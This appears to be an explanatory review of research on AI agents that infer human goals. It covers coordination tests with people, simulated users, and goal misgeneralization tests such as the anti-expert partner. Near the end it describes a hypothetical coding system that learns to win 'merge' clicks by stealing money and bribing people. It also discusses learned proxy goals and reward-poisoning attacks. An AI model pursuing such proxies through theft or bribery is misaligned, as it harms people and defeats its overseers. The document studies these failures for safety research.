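This result shows that the agent could cope with one person's movements. It is weak evidence about interaction, because the movements were recorded and the person couldn't wait when the agent fell behind. The researchers also switched off collisions so that the agent couldn't push the demonstrator off course, and the demonstrator's path was close to optimal. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* acknowledges that data from a single player on the study team can't support statistical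 claims about people in general.

### Ten people in the fruit game

Woodward and colleagues tested ten trained assistants by pairing them with ten people who were unfamiliar with the research. Each person played 20 games with the assistant and 20 without it, and the order of the two sets was random.

| Players | Joint score | From the person or principal | From the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained principal and assistant | 4.6 | 2.6 | 2.0 |
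| Person and assistant | 4.2 | 2.9 | 1.3 |
| Person and assistant, without the wrong-fruit games | 4.7 | 2.8 | 1.9 |
| Trained agent alone | 3.9 | 3.9 | – |
| Person alone | 3.8 | 3.8 | – |

People scored significantly higher with the assistant than alone. In 12% of the 200 games, the assistant collected the wrong fruit throughout. The gap between people and trained principals disappears when those games are excluded. Woodward and colleagues conclude that the assistants coordinated equally well with both.

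The averages also imply that the joint score in the wrong-fruit games was only about 0.5, with the assistant losing roughly three points. Compared with playing alone, a person therefore gained about 0.9 points from the assistant in most games and lost about 3.3 in the rest, a risk that isn't visible in the average improvement of 0.4.

The conclusion about coordination is less certain than it seems. The researchers compared selected human games with all the games of the trained pairs, and the human games they removed may also have had harder layouts. Ten people are too few to rule out a modest difference. Because each person played with a different assistant, a high error rate in one pair could come from either player. Each pair also played 20 games, which gave people time to get used to their assistant's habits, so the average doesn't show how well a pair would play in their first game.

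### Co-adaptation and partner populations

Woodward and colleagues attribute the inference errors to *co-adaptation*, meaning that the assistant had adjusted to how its own principal communicated. To illustrate the general problem, suppose two people meet in a narrow corridor, where passing smoothly is worth 1 and bumping into each other is worth 0. An agent that always trains with a partner who steps left learns a matching step and scores 1 every time. If half of all strangers step right, it averages 0.5 with them. An agent trained with both kinds of partner can wait to see which way the other one goes. If waiting lowers the score by 0.1, this agent scores 0.9 with everyone, slightly less than the first agent scores in training.

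Carroll and colleagues (2019), in *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination*, studied this problem in a simplified version of Overcooked, a video game in which players cook together. Some agents trained by *self-play*, meaning with copies of themselves, and others trained in a group of learning agents. Both did very well with agents like themselves but significantly worse with a model that imitated human play. Tests with real people showed the same pattern, though less strongly. Agents designed around the human model did better, mainly because they adapted to what the person was doing. With a planning algorithm instead of a trained agent, modeling the human helped only if the planner had the exact model of the player it faced.

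A group of partners therefore doesn't help much if they all play alike. *Collaborating with Humans without Human Data* (Strouse, McKee and colleagues, 2021) introduced Fictitious Co-Play, in which 32 networks learn the game separately by self-play. The designers save three versions of each: one before any training, one that earns about half the final reward, and one at the end. A new agent then trains with these 96 partners in random order. The partners' weights stay fixed, so the new agent has to adjust to them.

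*Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) explains that separate training runs add variety in conventions, while the earlier versions add variety in skill. The sphere-world researchers reported that agents trained this way played well with people on the task the agents had practiced.

*A Hierarchical Approach to Population Training for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) shows how narrow a single training partner can be, even one based on human data. The table gives the average rewards two agents earned with a varied group of new artificial partners.

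| Kitchen | Trained with one human model | Trained with Fictitious Co-Play |
|---|---|---|
| Cramped Room | 106 | 173 |
| Asymmetric Advantages | 126 | 257 |
| Counter Circuit | 3 | 66 |

The comparison favors Fictitious Co-Play because the test partners had also learned by self-play. Still, an agent that almost completely fails with them in one kitchen has evidently learned to rely on its one training partner's habits.

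A population of training partners can also lack a strategy that people commonly use. *Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (2024) describes a kitchen where players can make onion soup or tomato soup. If one player starts on onions and the other on tomatoes, they can get stuck permanently. A method designed to produce varied partners therefore left out the tomato strategy. The researchers trained a network on this population to generate more partners, but it couldn't supply the missing strategy either. Agents trained with either set of partners did poorly with new human players. The agents that did best with people were trained with partners from a generator that also used recordings of human play to decide which kinds of partners to produce more often.

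In all these kitchens, both players know that they should deliver soup. The experiments therefore support training with a population of partners to improve coordination, whereas the errors in the fruit game were about the goal. Varied partners might also help an agent infer goals, but the Overcooked results don't establish how much they would reduce wrong guesses about what a real person wants.

### Building a human model from 18 recordings

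Laidlaw and colleagues put more effort into making a single partner realistic. They recorded five people building houses in Minecraft for a total of 18 episodes. In half of the episodes, the person worked alone, and in the other half an experienced player helped without seeing the plan. Four of the five people had played Minecraft before.

The researchers used the recordings to compare eight human models. Two learned to build by reinforcement learning alone, one with PPO and one with AlphaZero. Three learned to imitate the recordings, one from the solo episodes, one from the assisted episodes and one from both. The last three each combined one of these imitators with search, using a method called piKL.

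The researchers measured prediction error by *cross-entropy*, the average of $-\log p_t$, where $p_t$ is the probability the model gave to the action the person took at time $t$. Lower is better. They tested imitation-based models on recordings the models hadn't trained on. Each model also built 1,000 houses alone, so that the researchers could compare its speed with real people's. The imitation results in the table are for the versions that used all 18 recordings.

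| Human model | Error, person alone | Error, person with helper | House after 5 minutes | House after 20 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 12.23 | 12.24 | 96% | 100% |
| AlphaZero | 6.85 | 6.52 | 97% | 100% |
| Imitation | 1.89 | 1.99 | 17% | 71% |
| Imitation plus planning | 1.98 | 2.20 | 44% | 91% |
| Real people | – | – | 42% | 95% |

With natural logarithms, an error of 1.98 corresponds to a typical probability of about 14% for the person's actual move, out of thousands of possible moves. For AlphaZero, the probability is about 0.1%. A model trained only for reward finishes the house efficiently, but its training doesn't reward placing the blocks in the order a person would.

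The imitator predicts single moves best but builds too slowly. After a small mistake, it faces a situation slightly different from any in the recordings, which makes the next mistake more likely. An assistant trained with it would adapt to a partner who leaves much more of the house unfinished than real people do.

piKL uses the plan of the house to search for moves that earn reward, but it starts from the imitator's probabilities. The constant $c$ sets the weight of these probabilities. With $c = 10$, the model built 60% of the house in five minutes and had a prediction error of 2.28. With $c = 50$, the error fell to 1.91, but the model built only 36%. Laidlaw and colleagues chose $c = 30$, which came close to the human pace with only slightly worse prediction.

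The imitator's memory also helped, since removing it raised the error for people building alone from 1.89 to 2.13. In the formal assistance game, a person's next move depends only on the goal and the current state, but real players evidently have habits and plans that show up over time. A model with memory can also represent several kinds of player at once, because the first moves indicate whether to continue like a beginner or an expert.

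To choose among the eight models, the researchers trained an assistant with each one and tested every assistant with all eight. Imitation plus planning produced the best assistants overall, and the two reward-maximizing models produced the worst, so the researchers used the piKL model based on all the recordings. However, that model's only evidence of how people behave with an assistant came from nine episodes with a human helper, who probably made different mistakes than an AI assistant would.

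### Sixteen people test the Minecraft assistant

Laidlaw and colleagues then recruited 16 people. Each received a different house that hadn't appeared in training and built it five times: first for practice, then once alone, once with AssistanceZero, once with the assistant fine-tuned to imitate an expert, and once with an experienced human player who couldn't see the plan.

People get faster when they build the same house again, so the researchers varied the order of the four conditions with a Latin square, which puts each condition in each position equally often. They told participants nothing about the assistants, not even whether the three differed.

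| Assistant | Average helpfulness, from 1 to 5 | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned to imitate an expert | 1.7 | 1.4 to 2.0 |
| AssistanceZero | 3.1 | 2.7 to 3.5 |
| Experienced human player | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 |

With AssistanceZero, participants also placed and broke significantly fewer blocks than when they built alone. The assistant's weights did not change during the study, so this is good evidence that an assistant trained with a human model can help people it has not interacted with before.

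Participants were particularly impressed by how the assistant used corrections. In one example, it built the walls too high. When the player broke one of the extra blocks, the assistant removed the others, because it had treated the player's correction as evidence about the height of the whole wall.

The assistant still fell far short of the human helper, and the reported results don't show how much of the gap comes from wrong guesses about the house. An assistant may get a low rating because it stands in the way or works too slowly, even if it understands the plan. The participants also built from a plan that the researchers gave them and showed on the screen. Someone designing a house as they go may change their mind halfway through, and the assistant was not trained for that.

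### Language models in the role of the user

For conversational tasks, designers can use a language model to play the user, which is much cheaper than recording people. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) measured how closely such simulated users resemble real ones. The study had 451 people play customers in 165 airline and retail tasks and compared them with 31 simulators, using the same customer-service agent throughout.

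An index from 0 to 100 combines six measures. Four concern how users behave, one compares how often the agent succeeds, and one compares users' ratings of the agent. Separate groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another, and the best simulator scored 76.0.

The simulators were generally too easy to work with. For example, when GPT-4o played the customer, 49% of its messages were polite, compared with 15.3% for people, and only 1% were short, compared with 29%. Simulators tended to give order numbers and other details at once, and when the agent made a mistake, they tended to try another approach instead of complaining. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Such simulators are poor practice for an agent learning to infer goals, because they remove much of the uncertainty it is supposed to resolve.

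The general-purpose simulators that Zhou and colleagues report in detail date from 2025 or earlier. Newer models may do better, but outside the GPT series, stronger models weren't reliably more realistic. Four models trained specifically to imitate users or people scored between 46.9 and 67.2. In a small trial, instructions based on the observed differences made some behaviors more realistic but lowered the overall index from 70.9 to 64.6.

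The reward can also differ from people's judgment. The benchmark automatically checks whether the database ends up in the expected state. People considered the task successful in 70.6% of the conversations that failed this check, and unsuccessful or only partly successful in 33% of those that passed. They disagree with the check partly because an agent may correctly refuse a request that company policy forbids. Still, an agent trained on this check would often get a reward that doesn't match the customer's experience.

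Averages over all users can also hide differences between groups. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Simulated users were worst at standing in for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English. Changing the language model that played the user also shifted the agent's success rate by up to 9 percentage points.

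Simulated users can also interfere with training. In *EAU*, Cai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe simulated users that drift from their assigned character, change what they want or reveal information that the agent should have asked for. In some episodes, their method replaces the language-model user with one that follows explicit rules about what to reveal and when. A second AI system adjusts these rules as training proceeds. The agents improved on three benchmarks, but those benchmarks also use simulated users, so the improvement doesn't show that the agents would work better with people.

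In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2025) tested whether such training transfers. They gave a small language model a few of a user's choices between pairs of answers and trained it to predict that user's preferences on other questions. The model then wrote new answers for people who were not in its training data, using only their choices as input. For general questions, the training users were 1,500 characters that a language model had invented, with varied ages, genders and locations.

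The researchers wanted these users to differ from one another but each to make consistent choices. A short description might not mention food, so the same character could prefer vegan cake in one comparison and a steakhouse in another. The researchers added details until the description determined the character's choice. Before this step, repeated choices by the same character were almost random, with an entropy of 0.64, compared with 0.69 for a coin flip. Afterward, the entropy was 0.13.

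Fifty real people then made some choices and judged answers to 11 new questions. They preferred the personalized answer to the original model's answer in 68.2% of comparisons, and to the answer from a model fine-tuned on varied answers from the same dataset in 72.3%. With simulated users, the method had beaten the original model 82.6% of the time, or 90.3% when it first wrote a description of the user.

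Some of the advantage with real people may not come from inferring their preferences. In tests with simulated users, a model given ordinary preference training, apparently without the individual's choices as input, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. People may have preferred the new answers because those answers were better for almost everyone. Singh and colleagues could have checked this by also showing each participant answers based on somebody else's choices.

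### A protocol for a human test

A useful test should show how often the agent gets the goal wrong and how well it works with people when it gets the goal right. It also needs enough participants. If $n$ people play $m$ games each and games by the same person have correlation $\rho$, they provide about as much information as

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nm}{1 + (m-1)\rho}$$

independent games. Suppose the agent infers the wrong goal in 12% of games and $\rho = 0.1$. Ten people with 20 games each then give a 95% margin of error of about 8 percentage points. Having the same ten people play 80 games each reduces it only to about 7 points, while having 40 people play 20 games each reduces it to about 4. Forty people also give a better than 80% chance of detecting a difference between two conditions of half a standard deviation, measured across participants.

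The test could proceed as follows:

1. Recruit at least 40 people with different levels of experience. None should belong to the research team or have supplied data for the training partner.
2. Have each person play alone, with the agent, and with a version of the agent that receives the goal as an input. Add a human helper if possible. Balance the order and don't tell participants which assistant they have.
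3. Record the goal before every episode. Assign it in some episodes and let participants choose it in others, because people may behave differently when they are playing a role.
4. Decide in advance what counts as an inference error, for example that most of the agent's useful actions in the second half of an episode fit a different goal. Someone who doesn't know the condition should apply the rule.
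5. In episodes without an inference error, count coordination errors, such as collisions, duplicated work, long waits and actions that the person has to undo.
6. Report the results for each participant, and report first games separately from later ones.

The version that knows the goal makes it possible to separate the two losses without removing episodes after the fact. If $S$ is the average score,

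$$\begin{aligned} \text{inference loss} &= S_{\text{told, person}} - S_{\text{inferring, person}},\\ \text{coordination loss} &= S_{\text{told, training partner}} - S_{\text{told, person}}. \end{aligned}$$

The coordination loss includes any difference in skill between people and the training partner. Researchers can estimate this difference by having each play alone. In the fruit game, it was only 0.1 points.

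Designers don't need to run a test of this size on every version of an agent. Zhou and colleagues recommend using simulated users for broad comparisons of agents, then having people complete a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones from each domain. If the two rankings differ, designers should rely on the one from people.

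## Testing whether the agent pursues the goal or follows the person

An agent that pursues the goal and an agent that only follows its partner behave the same way when the partner is always right, so even a good result with real people may not show which kind of agent it is. Shah and colleagues tested this by pairing the sphere-world agent with a partner that was always wrong. The agent kept following this partner even as its own score turned negative.

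### The anti-expert

Shah and colleagues replaced the expert bot from training with an *anti-expert*, a bot that always goes to a wrong sphere next. They tested the agent with each kind of partner on 100 random seeds, in worlds with obstacles and five spheres. The partner stayed visible for the whole episode. As in training, the agent's input included its past rewards.

An agent that does nothing or moves at random usually ends with 0 or 1 point. With the anti-expert, the trained agent scored far lower. The first sphere earns a point and each wrong one after it loses a point, so an agent that follows an anti-expert into $k$ spheres ends with $2-k$ points. In the five-sphere game where an expert bot averaged 23.5 points, the bot must have entered about 24 spheres per episode. Following an anti-expert into that many spheres would give a score of −22.

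The agent could have avoided most of this by learning from its losses. Five spheres allow 12 orders, if both directions around a cycle count as one. Suppose the anti-expert visits four different spheres and the agent, following it, loses a point on each of the three steps between them. The first penalty leaves six possible orders, the second leaves two, and the third leaves only the right one. An agent that drew these conclusions would have −2 points after four spheres. It could then visit the spheres in the right order and end with +18 after 24 spheres.

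Shah and colleagues call a failure goal misgeneralization only if the agent behaves well in training, then behaves badly in a new situation while visibly keeping its skills. The agent must also perform some non-trivial task almost optimally in the new situation, so that one can attribute a goal to it. The agent with the anti-expert meets these conditions because it navigates a world full of obstacles and follows its partner very well. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view of the world vertically, it got stuck near the top of the map, which they count as a failure of skill.

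Their formal definition adds that the agent must be capable of the intended task in the new situation, meaning that it could do the task well after a little tuning. This is harder to establish, because an agent with an anti-expert has to find the right order by experimenting, and *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* shows the same agent failing to solve the task without a bot in one episode. The agent may have followed the anti-expert because it couldn't do anything better, but standing still requires no skill and would have avoided most of the loss. Agents trained without an expert learned to avoid the spheres for this reason.

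Another episode in that preprint is harder to explain by a lack of skill. The bot showed the right order for 900 steps and then a wrong one for 900 steps. When the bot instead disappears at the halfway point, the agent can continue in the right order alone, so it has the necessary information in memory by then. But when the bot stayed and switched to the wrong order, the agent followed it, abandoning an order that had been earning it points. The plot covers a single episode, so it doesn't show how often the agent does this. The earlier finding that the agent repeats a wrong order after the bot has left is also illustrated by a plot of one episode.

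The sphere-world agent, unlike many of Shah and colleagues' examples, came from a project with a different purpose, so it is somewhat better evidence that ordinary training for goal inference can produce an agent that follows the person instead of pursuing the goal.

### A language model that asked "What's 6?"

A few examples in a prompt can have the same effect. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter DeepMind language model from 2021, ten sample conversations in which a user asks a computer to evaluate an expression such as $j + o - 6$. Every expression had exactly two unknown variables, and the computer asked for each value in turn before giving the answer. They also stated in the prompt that the computer asks for any unknown values and gives the result once it knows them all.

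The researchers then tried expressions with zero to three unknowns, using 100 random prompts for each number. Gopher generalized correctly to one unknown and to three. But when the user asked for $6 + 2$, it replied "What's 6?" and gave the answer, 8, only after the user typed "6". This behavior fits the goal of asking at least one question before answering. The ten samples fit both this goal and the intended one, because each required a question. Only the written description distinguished the two goals, and it didn't lead Gopher to follow the intended one.

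A needless question does little harm, and a 2021 model is poor evidence about current ones. However, *Imitation Dominates Reinforcement* (2026) suggests that the tendency to imitate persists in a related setting. It studies language models with fixed weights whose input lists earlier attempts at a task, each followed by the reward it earned. Such a model could in principle repeat the good attempts and avoid the bad ones, but the paper concludes that this kind of learning is closer to learning from examples than to reinforcement learning.

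### How much one penalty can reveal

The sphere-world agent never trained with a misleading partner, so it had no reason to connect a penalty with its partner. Suppose instead that 10% of training partners mislead the agent. Following a misleading partner to a sphere brings a penalty with probability 0.8. Following a good one does so with probability 0.02, for instance because the agent brushes against another sphere on the way. After a single penalty, the probability that the partner is misleading is

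$$\frac{0.1 \times 0.8}{0.1 \times 0.8 + 0.9 \times 0.02} = \frac{0.080}{0.098} \approx 0.82.$$

With this belief, following the partner to one more sphere would lose about 0.3 points on average, so the agent should stop. How quickly it should become suspicious depends on how common misleading partners were in training.

| Misleading partners in training | After one penalty | After two | After three |
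|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 82% | 99.4% | 99.99% |
| 1% | 29% | 94% | 99.8% |
| 0.01% | 0.4% | 14% | 86% |
| None | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In the last row, the agent treats every penalty as bad luck. Ten penalties in a row have a probability of about $10^{-17}$ with a good partner, but the agent's prior rules out any other explanation.

A tiny share of misleading partners may not be enough in practice, even though the table shows that three penalties could overcome a prior of 0.01%. With the scores from the earlier example, a follower ends 40 points below an agent that works out the right order from its penalties. The follower's average loss is 4 points per episode if one episode in ten has an anti-expert, but only 0.004 points if one in 10,000 does, which puts hardly any pressure on the agent to learn anything other than following.

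How quickly the agent detects a misleading partner also depends on the kinds of partner it trained with. Suppose each training partner was either good or misleading for a whole episode, in the proportions of the first row, and the agent now meets one that is right for twelve spheres and wrong after that. The twelve rewards are such strong evidence of a good partner that the agent needs six penalties in a row before "misleading" becomes the more likely explanation. To react faster, it would have to train with partners that change during an episode.

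### A set of tests

Shah and colleagues point out that a learned goal can depend on any feature that stayed fixed during training, and they suggest varying these features systematically to see which ones matter. For a goal-inferring agent, they often include a partner who is always right, the absence of anyone else, and goals that don't move. Each test in the table changes one such feature. The middle column describes an agent that pursues the goal. The last column gives an alternative explanation for the agent's success in training and describes how the agent would behave if that explanation were correct.

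| Test | If the agent pursues the goal | If a rival explanation is right |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-expert: the partner is always wrong | It stops following after a few penalties | It follows its partner regardless, and its score keeps falling |
| Random partner: the partner moves without purpose | It does about as well as when alone | It follows anything that moves, and does worse than alone |
| Partner that turns wrong midway | It keeps to what it learned in the first half | It copies the latest demonstration and changes course |
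| Goals moved after the demonstration | It goes to their new places | It stored a route and goes to their old places |
| Conflicting signals | It favors the signal that has been more reliable | It always obeys the same kind of signal |
| Signal from someone other than the principal | It keeps working toward the principal's goal | It follows whoever is visible or most active |

The sphere-world agent was given the first three tests and failed the ones with the anti-expert and the partner that turned wrong. Bhoopchand and colleagues propose a test that moves the goals but don't report running it. No single test is enough. For example, the two-option test shows that the agent isn't solving the task independently, but it doesn't show whether the agent is pursuing the goal or following its partner, because both directions were right.

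**A fair test gives the agent evidence that its partner is wrong.** The sphere-world agent could detect an anti-expert from its own rewards. The assistant in the fruit game sees no rewards, so if a principal who wants lemons consistently collects plums, the assistant has no way to discover the mistake. The tester has to supply other evidence, for example by having the principal object whenever the assistant takes a plum. If the assistant keeps collecting plums after that, it is following the principal's movements instead of the goal.

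**A random partner provides a baseline.** An agent may do badly with an anti-expert because it learns nothing useful from the anti-expert, or because it follows the anti-expert. A random partner also gives no useful information, but it doesn't systematically lead the agent to the wrong spheres. If the agent does about as well with a random partner as it does alone, but much worse with an anti-expert, it evidently follows purposeful movement, wherever that leads. The tester should use the same layouts in all conditions, including one with a good partner and one with no partner.

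**A partner who changes behavior may have changed their mind.** In the sphere world, the order stays the same throughout an episode, so an agent that knows the order should ignore a bot that goes the wrong way. But a real principal who switches from lemons to plums may now want plums. The test therefore needs one version in which the goal changes and another in which the partner makes a mistake, with some sign of which has happened. An agent that switches in both versions is copying the latest behavior, and one that switches in neither is ignoring evidence that the goal has changed.

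**Moving the goals works best if the old route becomes entirely wrong.** If the five spheres swap places at random when the expert leaves, the old route has a one-in-twelve chance of still being correct. The tester can instead choose a swap that makes every step of the old route lead to a wrong sphere. An agent that remembers the order of the colors gains a point per sphere, while an agent that remembers the route loses a point at every step after the first. Passing this test doesn't mean the agent can recognize a wrong demonstration, since it could remember a wrong order of colors just as well.

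**When a person's signals conflict, the right answer depends on how reliable each signal is.** Suppose a person says "plums" but walks toward the lemons, and both fruits were equally likely beforehand. If their words are right 90% of the time and their movements 70% of the time, independently of each other, the probability that they want plums is 79%. If their words are right only 60% of the time, the probability is 39%. A tester can let the agent observe how reliable each signal is and then present the same conflict. An agent that infers the goal should choose plums in the first case and lemons in the second. The robot policy in *Any2Act* followed the demonstration when it conflicted with the written instruction, but we can't tell whether it weighed the two or always puts demonstrations first unless we vary their reliability.

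Many agents have never had to work out whom to follow. *Selective imitation on the basis of reward function similarity* (2023) notes that imitation learning typically assumes a single possible demonstrator, an assumption that soon fails outside controlled settings. A kitchen robot, for example, might see a guest open the wrong drawer. To test whether the assistant in the fruit game follows the right person, a tester could add a bystander who collects plums while the principal collects lemons. Swapping the two players' positions and appearance in half of the episodes would show whether the assistant identifies the principal by their role or merely prefers, say, the nearer player.

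### Training with partners that are sometimes wrong

Bhoopchand and colleagues expect that training with more varied experts would produce *selective social learning*, where the agent decides what to learn from whom and when to explore on its own. *Balancing utility and cognitive cost in social representation* (2023) uses the term more narrowly, to mean identifying the best agent to learn from among several the learner can watch. Shah and colleagues also endorse training with more varied experts, but neither group reports training a sphere-world agent this way.

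The nearest result for a goal-inferring agent comes from Ndousse and colleagues' grid game, where the successful agents followed an expert only after the expert had found the order. The sphere-world agent had little chance to learn when to follow.

The game made this easier by using color to show how well each player was doing. A player gradually changed from red to blue as it collected rewards and turned red again after a penalty. Ndousse and colleagues leave it to future work to have agents judge a partner's success without such a cue. They also do not include experts that pursue a different goal. The color could mislead an agent in that case, because a player who skillfully pursues something else also collects rewards and turns blue.

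An agent that stops following its partner needs another way to pursue the goal. In the sphere world, training with misleading bots might only teach the agent to stand still, since it can't find the order alone. Ndousse and colleagues' agents kept the ability to find the order alone if most of their later episodes were solitary. *Artificial Generational Intelligence* similarly found that agents improved on their predecessors when training balanced social and independent learning. A designer would probably have to combine misleading partners with solitary episodes.

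Studies outside this kind of training show that it is hard to balance learning from others with exploring independently. In *Emergent social transmission of model-based representations without inference* (2026), most simulated learners benefited from an expert, but one simple type did worse than its counterpart that learned alone. It relied too much on the expert and had poor estimates of what to do away from the expert's path. In *From Solo to Social Learning* (2026), language models chose repeatedly between options with unknown payoffs, either alone or with information from others. Some did worse with the information, partly because they copied choices instead of exploring and partly because they used up their token budget before choosing. Making the models explore independently or finish their turns helped some of them but didn't reliably close the gap.

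Designers can also corrupt the agent's other sources of information during training. *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks* (2025) adds a training stage for an agent that learns in context from rewards. In this stage, an attacker falsifies the rewards in the agent's input, and the agent learns to predict the best action despite the false rewards. The attacker and the agent take turns improving over many rounds. This setup has no partner, but a designer could apply the same idea to goal inference by letting the attacker control what the partner demonstrates.

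### Keeping several goals open and asking

An agent that keeps several possible goals open can ask the person when those goals conflict. Shah and colleagues describe an assistant that learns from the past bookings of a traveler named Alice. She always chose a non-stop night flight over flights with a stop. One explanation is that she dislikes high prices, stops and night flights, but dislikes stops most. Another is that she dislikes stops but likes high prices and night flights.

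The two explanations correspond to weights of $(-1, -5, -3)$ and $(1, -5, 2)$ on price, stops and flying at night. Suppose Alice is choosing between two non-stop flights, a daytime one that costs 4 units and a night one that costs 9. The first set of weights gives scores of −4 and −12, so the assistant should book the daytime flight. The second gives 4 and 11, so it should book the night flight. An assistant that settles on the second explanation makes the worse choice, while one that keeps both can see that they disagree and ask Alice.

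One way to keep several explanations is to use an *ensemble*, a group of networks trained separately on the same data. Shah and colleagues warn that an agent that acts only when the whole group agrees may be too cautious to be useful, while one that averages over the possibilities depends heavily on its prior. The networks may also all learn the same wrong explanation. If ten sphere-world agents all trained with perfect experts, all ten might follow an anti-expert, so their agreement would not show that they had learned the goal.

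Some goal-inferring agents already keep several hypotheses about the person's goal, including Ren and colleagues' agent, which tolerates some wrong answers, and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant, which asks questions. Neither study included an anti-expert, a partner that consistently demonstrates the wrong thing, so there is less evidence about anti-experts than about occasional mistakes and unclear requests.

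It also matters whom the agent asks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues describe 2024 work by Trinh and others on agents that recognize an unfamiliar situation and accept a penalty to ask an expert for the best action. This assumes that the expert is right. An agent that suspects its partner of misleading it gains little by asking the same partner, unless the partner's answers are more reliable than their actions, as they usually are when someone absentmindedly opens the wrong drawer.

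### Choosing training tasks by regret

Both repairs so far require the designers to anticipate that a partner might mislead the agent. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested a method that searches for such situations during training, using a measure called *regret*. The regret of a policy $\pi$ in a training task $\theta$ is the gap between the best achievable score and the score the policy gets:

$$G(\pi; \theta) = \max_{\pi'} V(\pi'; \theta) - V(\pi; \theta),$$

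where $V$ is the expected total reward. An agent that pursues a proxy goal has no regret in tasks where the proxy works and a lot of regret where it fails. If a second program, the adversary, keeps selecting the tasks with the highest regret, the agent will train more and more on the situations that expose its proxy. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that if a policy comes within $\varepsilon$ of the lowest possible worst-case regret, it also comes within $\varepsilon$ of the best score under any mixture of the available tasks. A rule that works only in common situations can't achieve this.

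One study compared two adversaries with ordinary domain randomization in three maze games. One adversary keeps a collection of high-regret levels and replays them, and the other also makes small random changes to these levels. In the game where a mouse should find cheese that is usually in a corner, both adversaries succeeded when 1% of levels had the cheese elsewhere, while domain randomization needed about 10%. When the level-changing adversary was given the best possible score for each level, it prevented misgeneralization in all three games at every nonzero share tested, down to one level in 100,000.

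In practice, the adversary has to estimate the best possible score. The researchers' general-purpose estimate was the highest score the agent had ever reached on the level in question. In a game with keys and chests, the agent rarely scored well by chance on the levels that mattered, and the level-changing adversary using this estimate did worse than domain randomization.

This work used agents that had a fixed goal and could see the whole maze. No comparable experiment has been done with the goal-inferring agents described here, but the approach could be extended to them by having the adversary choose the partner as well as the layout. Estimating regret could be even more difficult in that setting. If an agent has always followed its anti-expert and scored −22, its best recorded score is also −22, so the estimated regret is zero in the episodes where the true regret is largest. A designer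 could avoid this by calculating a better estimate from the known order of the spheres.

An agent that has to infer the order can't match one that already knows it. Even the best possible learner has some regret if the partner stands still all episode. An adversary might then keep choosing partners that give no information, and the agent would learn nothing more from them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their guarantee to agents with a limited view by allowing for the regret that no policy can avoid, and training for goal inference would need a similar correction.

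A language model can also propose the missing situations. In *Reinforcement Learning from LLM Feedback to Counteract Goal Misgeneralization*, Nait El Barj and Sautory (2024) gave GPT-4 Turbo recordings of an agent attempting mazes where the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. In 80% of queries, GPT-4 Turbo identified that the agent couldn't distinguish the cheese from its location. The researchers then ran the agent in mazes with the cheese anywhere, had GPT-4 Turbo compare pairs of attempts, and trained a reward model on its choices. They used this reward model to finish training the agent in the original mazes.

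The new reward improved the agent's performance in seven training settings, which differed in how far the cheese could be from the corner. It made no difference in three others, including the one where the cheese was always in the corner. A better reward can't correct a proxy in levels where the proxy and the goal require the same moves. Like the regret experiments, this study used a fixed goal. Its results suggest that changing how designers score the sphere-world agent would do little unless the agent's training partners are sometimes wrong.

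## Whether learned goal inference removes the proxy problem or moves it

Random goals prevent an agent from succeeding by pursuing one fixed goal, but they don't determine how it learns to respond to the people it watches. The sphere-world agent met a new order of spheres in every training episode, yet it still followed an anti-expert into one penalty after another. A critic can take this as evidence that goal inference only moves the proxy problem. A defender can answer that the training had a gap the designers know how to close. Which view is stronger depends largely on whether the new problem is smaller than the old one.

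### The case for learning to infer goals

Suppose a company wants to put robots into 100 households with different habits. If it trains each household's goals into a robot's weights, it needs 100 training runs, and every run can produce a proxy that nobody notices. A robot that infers goals has to learn only one relation, between what people do or say and what they want. Training across the households will eliminate a rule such as "spoons go in the top drawer", because it fails in most of them. The company can also spend its whole testing budget on that relation.

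Errors are also easier to correct. A player corrected the Minecraft assistant by breaking one misplaced block, whereas only retraining could correct the CoinRun agent.

Uncertainty about the goal also gives an agent a reason to ask questions and to let people stop it. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) sets out computer scientist Stuart Russell's three principles behind this idea. The robot's only objective is to realize human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and its ultimate source of information about them is human behavior. Laidlaw and colleagues describe how this could work for a coding assistant. If the training reward depends on tests the user can't see, the assistant gains by finding bugs the user has missed. An assistant trained on the user's approval has no such reason to look for them.

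### The argument that the problem only moves

The opposing argument has four steps:

1. Training changes the weights according to the score, whatever the network is pursuing.
2. Even when the goal changes in every episode, several policies can earn the same score. They include "serve the principal's goal", "copy whoever is visible" and "produce the signals that went with reward".
3. The score therefore can't decide among these policies.
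4. The choice is as open as it was with a fixed goal, except that it now concerns how the agent treats people.

Shah and colleagues give a hypothetical example of an agent that pursues signals. A company trains a coding system on programmers' judgments, and programmers merge its good contributions into their projects. The system learns the goal of getting people to click "merge". At first, writing useful code is the best way to do this. Later it finds that it can steal money and bribe people to click. Shah and colleagues consider the details implausible, but know of no technical reason that rules out a catastrophe of this type.

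**Selection by score.** Hubinger and colleagues (2019), in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, express this step as

$$\theta^* = \arg\max_\theta \mathbb{E}\left[S(\pi_\theta)\right], \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_\pi \mathbb{E}\left[G_\theta(\pi)\right],$$

where $S$ is the training score and $G_\theta$ the goal that a network with weights $\theta$ pursues. The score depends on $G_\theta$ only through the behavior $\pi_\theta$, so two goals that lead to the same behavior get the same score. In their example, pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else does. An agent that wants to press the button and one that wants light behave identically. The delay shows that the reward comes from the lamp, but training that compares only behavior doesn't use this information.

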